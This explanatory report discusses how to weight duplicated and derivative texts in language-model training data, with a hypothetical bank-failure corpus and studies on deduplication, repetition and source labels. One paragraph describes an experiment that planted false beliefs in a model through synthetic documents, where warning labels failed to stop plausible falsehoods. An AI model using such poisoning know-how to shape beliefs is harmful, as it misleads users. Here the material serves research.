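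One way to judge these values is the formula for dependent witnesses, under which 400 texts are worth 20 independent ones only if the correlation between their errors is about 0.05. That is very low for texts that rely on a single essay, so a developer who cares only about evidence would choose a value well below 0.5, though a developer who wants the model to reflect what people talk about might choose a higher one.

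*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) applies the same formula to training data that combines images and text. It groups samples by meaning and makes each cluster's share of the training samples proportional to its size raised to a power. If a small cluster's quota exceeds its size, the software draws some samples more than once. The paper argues against flattening the distribution completely, so large clusters remain larger than small ones. It shows that the rule is practical, but similar images and captions in a cluster needn't have a common origin.

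Developers of text corpora already use rules of roughly this shape for near-copies. After removing duplicates, the *K2-V2* developers repeated each remaining web document according to how many copies it had had:

| Copies found | Weight of the remaining document |
|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 3 |
| Up to 100 | 5 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 |
| Over 1,000 | 10 |

They chose these weights by rule of thumb and small experiments. A page with 400 near-copies would get a weight of 8, the same as if a were about 0.35, and would have a 17% share against 40 unduplicated pages. But the software would count each of the 400 reworded restatements as a separate page with no copies, so their combined share would still be 91%.

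*FineWeb2* based its weights on quality instead. The developers grouped documents by number of copies and checked what proportion of each group their quality filters rejected. Documents in the group with the lowest rejection rate got a weight of 10, and those in groups with an above-average rate got 1. A much-copied page could therefore count for less than a moderately copied one. Models trained with these weights scored better on benchmarks, but the developers note that their tests didn't measure bias.

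Any such rule depends on finding the whole cluster. Suppose a is 0.5 and the software mistakenly splits the 400 restatements into 20 clusters of 20. Each cluster then gets a weight of about 4.5, for a total of 89, which raises the essay's share from 33% to 69%. If the software instead puts an independent study in the essay's cluster by mistake, that study's weight falls from 1 to about 0.05.

Estimating cluster sizes from a small sample is also risky. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of one web corpus, but 83% of a corpus built in the same way from 20 times as many files.

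### When extra copies help

Fang and colleagues provide the best evidence that repetition is not always a fault to correct. They ranked each document by a quality classifier and by its original number of copies, took the worse of the two ranks, and used it to decide how many times the document should appear in the training data.

In the first test, they selected 138 billion tokens from a corpus of 3.8 trillion and trained models with 7 billion parameters. In the second, good text was scarcer, because they had only 280 billion tokens to choose from, many of them duplicates. The second test used the classifier's score alone. The scores are averages over 22 tasks:

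| Selection | Plentiful text | Scarce text |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 44.4 | – |
| Natural duplicates kept | 34.1 | 34.1 |
| Best documents, once each | 46.1 | – |
| As many different documents as possible, about three times each | – | 40.4 |
| Best documents, four or five times each | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| More copies for better documents, up to four or five | 46.0 | 41.2 |

When there was plenty of text to choose from, adding another good document was at least as useful as repeating one. With less text, repeating the better documents more often worked best, but only by a small margin. Keeping the natural duplicates again did worst, so the results support choosing good documents to repeat, but not leaving accidental duplicates in the data.

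The researchers also found that ten passes over the best tenth of a corpus, as chosen by a quality classifier, produced better models than one pass over the whole corpus. This required stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small and reduces overfitting.

Choosing which documents to repeat by quality could still make the bank corpus more lopsided. If the classifier scored polished reviews higher than dense studies, and the developer used four copies of every restatement and one of every study, the essay's share would rise to 98%. Fang and colleagues warn that repeating or resampling data can contribute to bias and urge researchers to check for it, though their tests covered only loss and benchmarks.

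A developer could combine the two approaches by setting the cluster's total weight with m^a, then dividing that weight among its documents by quality. With a total of 20, for example, the essay could appear five times and the 15 most informative responses to it, including the corrections, once each.

### Labelling texts with their source

Labels might help the model learn which texts depend on which, but they don't change how much of each account the corpus contains.

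Most experiments have used labels that developers already have, such as web addresses. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put a site's domain name before each document during the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Based partly on tests with scrambled addresses, the researchers concluded that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A label such as "draws on essay 17" would group the documents derived from that essay in the same way.

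The labels also affected what the model wrote. It produced less toxic text when the prompt began with Wikipedia's address. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with 4chan's, a forum known for offensive posts.

Other studies suggest that the kind of label matters. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that adding web addresses sped up training, so that a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched one trained on 100 billion without them. It also found that labels for quality, topic or format made no noticeable difference. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), full addresses helped more than domain names alone. Naming the specific source might therefore work better than marking a text as a review, though neither study tested this.

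A model trained with labels can also do worse when the labels are missing. When Gao and colleagues kept labels throughout training, their model correctly answered 28.8% of a set of science questions without labels, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary model. Their method therefore ends with unlabelled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that labels improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones. Models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a few words. This matters for chatbots because many people ask them short questions with no source attached.

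This could also limit how much labels help in the bank example. A model might learn that texts labelled "essay 17" blame the chairman, but a user who asks why the bank failed won't include the label. If the unlabelled training data still has ten restatements for every study, the model may still blame the chairman. The developer would probably have to balance the unlabelled data too.

*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) came closer to teaching a model where its knowledge came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues gave each of 100,000 documents about invented people its own code, and trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the documents and codes. They then used half of the documents to fine-tune the model to answer questions and cite the right code, and tested it on the other half.

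Putting the code only at the start or end of a document worked poorly. When the code followed every sentence, the model's first choice of citation was right for 47.3% of its correct answers. But this lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A single code at the end also worked reasonably well if the model first recited the rest of the document.

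In these experiments, each fact came from only one document and reordered versions of its sentences. The researchers therefore didn't test whether a model can recognise that 400 documents all rely on one essay. Testing this would require giving each restatement one code for itself and another for its source.

A model may also learn a claim despite a warning label. Slocum and colleagues began every planted document with a line saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false parts. The warnings weakened the model's belief in obviously false claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones, even though the model recognised the documents as false when asked directly. A note that a review relies entirely on one essay is much milder than either warning.

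In contrast, the made-up tags in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues did change how much a model absorbed, possibly because those tags, unlike Slocum's warnings, were useful for predicting other training examples. The effect grew as the tags more reliably indicated which definitions matched the answers. Labels for dependent texts might therefore work only if the corpus also includes examples that the labels help predict, such as analyses that discount several reports because they all rely on one source.

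Schuster and colleagues showed that training can make a model less sensitive to repeated tables in a prompt, but they note that repeated information is much harder to find in realistic collections than in their test. None of these experiments on labels measured framing.

### Adding texts with other framings

A developer can also add texts that blame the regulator, instead of reducing the essay's weight. Another 360 would make the two accounts equally common, and a language model could produce them by rewriting each of the 40 studies nine times. The essay is 2.4% of the independent sources, and reducing its account to that share of the texts would require 400 versions of every study, or 16,000 texts in total.

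Those rewrites would form their own derivative clusters, repeating any errors the rewriting model introduced and omitting any caveats it dropped. Adding text also takes more training time than lowering weights. But varied explanations could help the model use the studies, especially those that are obscure or hard to read.

Balancing opinions for and against the chairman may leave the framing unchanged, because articles that defend him still make his conduct the main issue. To broaden the framing, the developer would need texts that start from other questions, such as what the regulator knew, why depositors panicked, or how the loan market worked.

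The closest test of this remedy is a pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues. They added documents about well-behaved AIs to the training data, which changed how models acted when prompts described them as AIs. They didn't test how the models framed the topic of AI.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a balanced corpus. Weighting every document equally gives the essay a 91% share, weighting both sides equally gives it 50%, and weighting every independent source equally gives it 2.4%. Each rule is fair in some sense, so fairness alone doesn't determine which one to use.

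Subjects with more than two sides are even harder. For AI risk, a developer might give loss of control, present harms, normal technology and scepticism a quarter of the weight each. But if the developer split present harms into harm to workers and harm to the environment, and weighted all five framings equally, present harms would get 40% of the weight instead of 25%. The developer could use expert opinion to set the weights instead, but would then have to choose the experts.

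Schuster and colleagues decline to say which sources a model should prefer, because they think no ranking suits every context. They think it is generally good to trust institutions, but that outside interests can capture them and that people on the margins of society are sometimes more credible than official sources.

The people who prepare the data often make this choice without saying so. The *xGen-small Technical Report* observes that many pipelines remove most copies but leave enough near-duplicates to give popular documents extra weight. It argues that developers should make the choice openly, when they sample the data. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* makes this possible for near-duplicates because it can keep each one and record its cluster and the cluster's size. With similar records for derivative clusters, a developer who disagreed with someone else's value of *a* could train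 on the same corpus with a different value.
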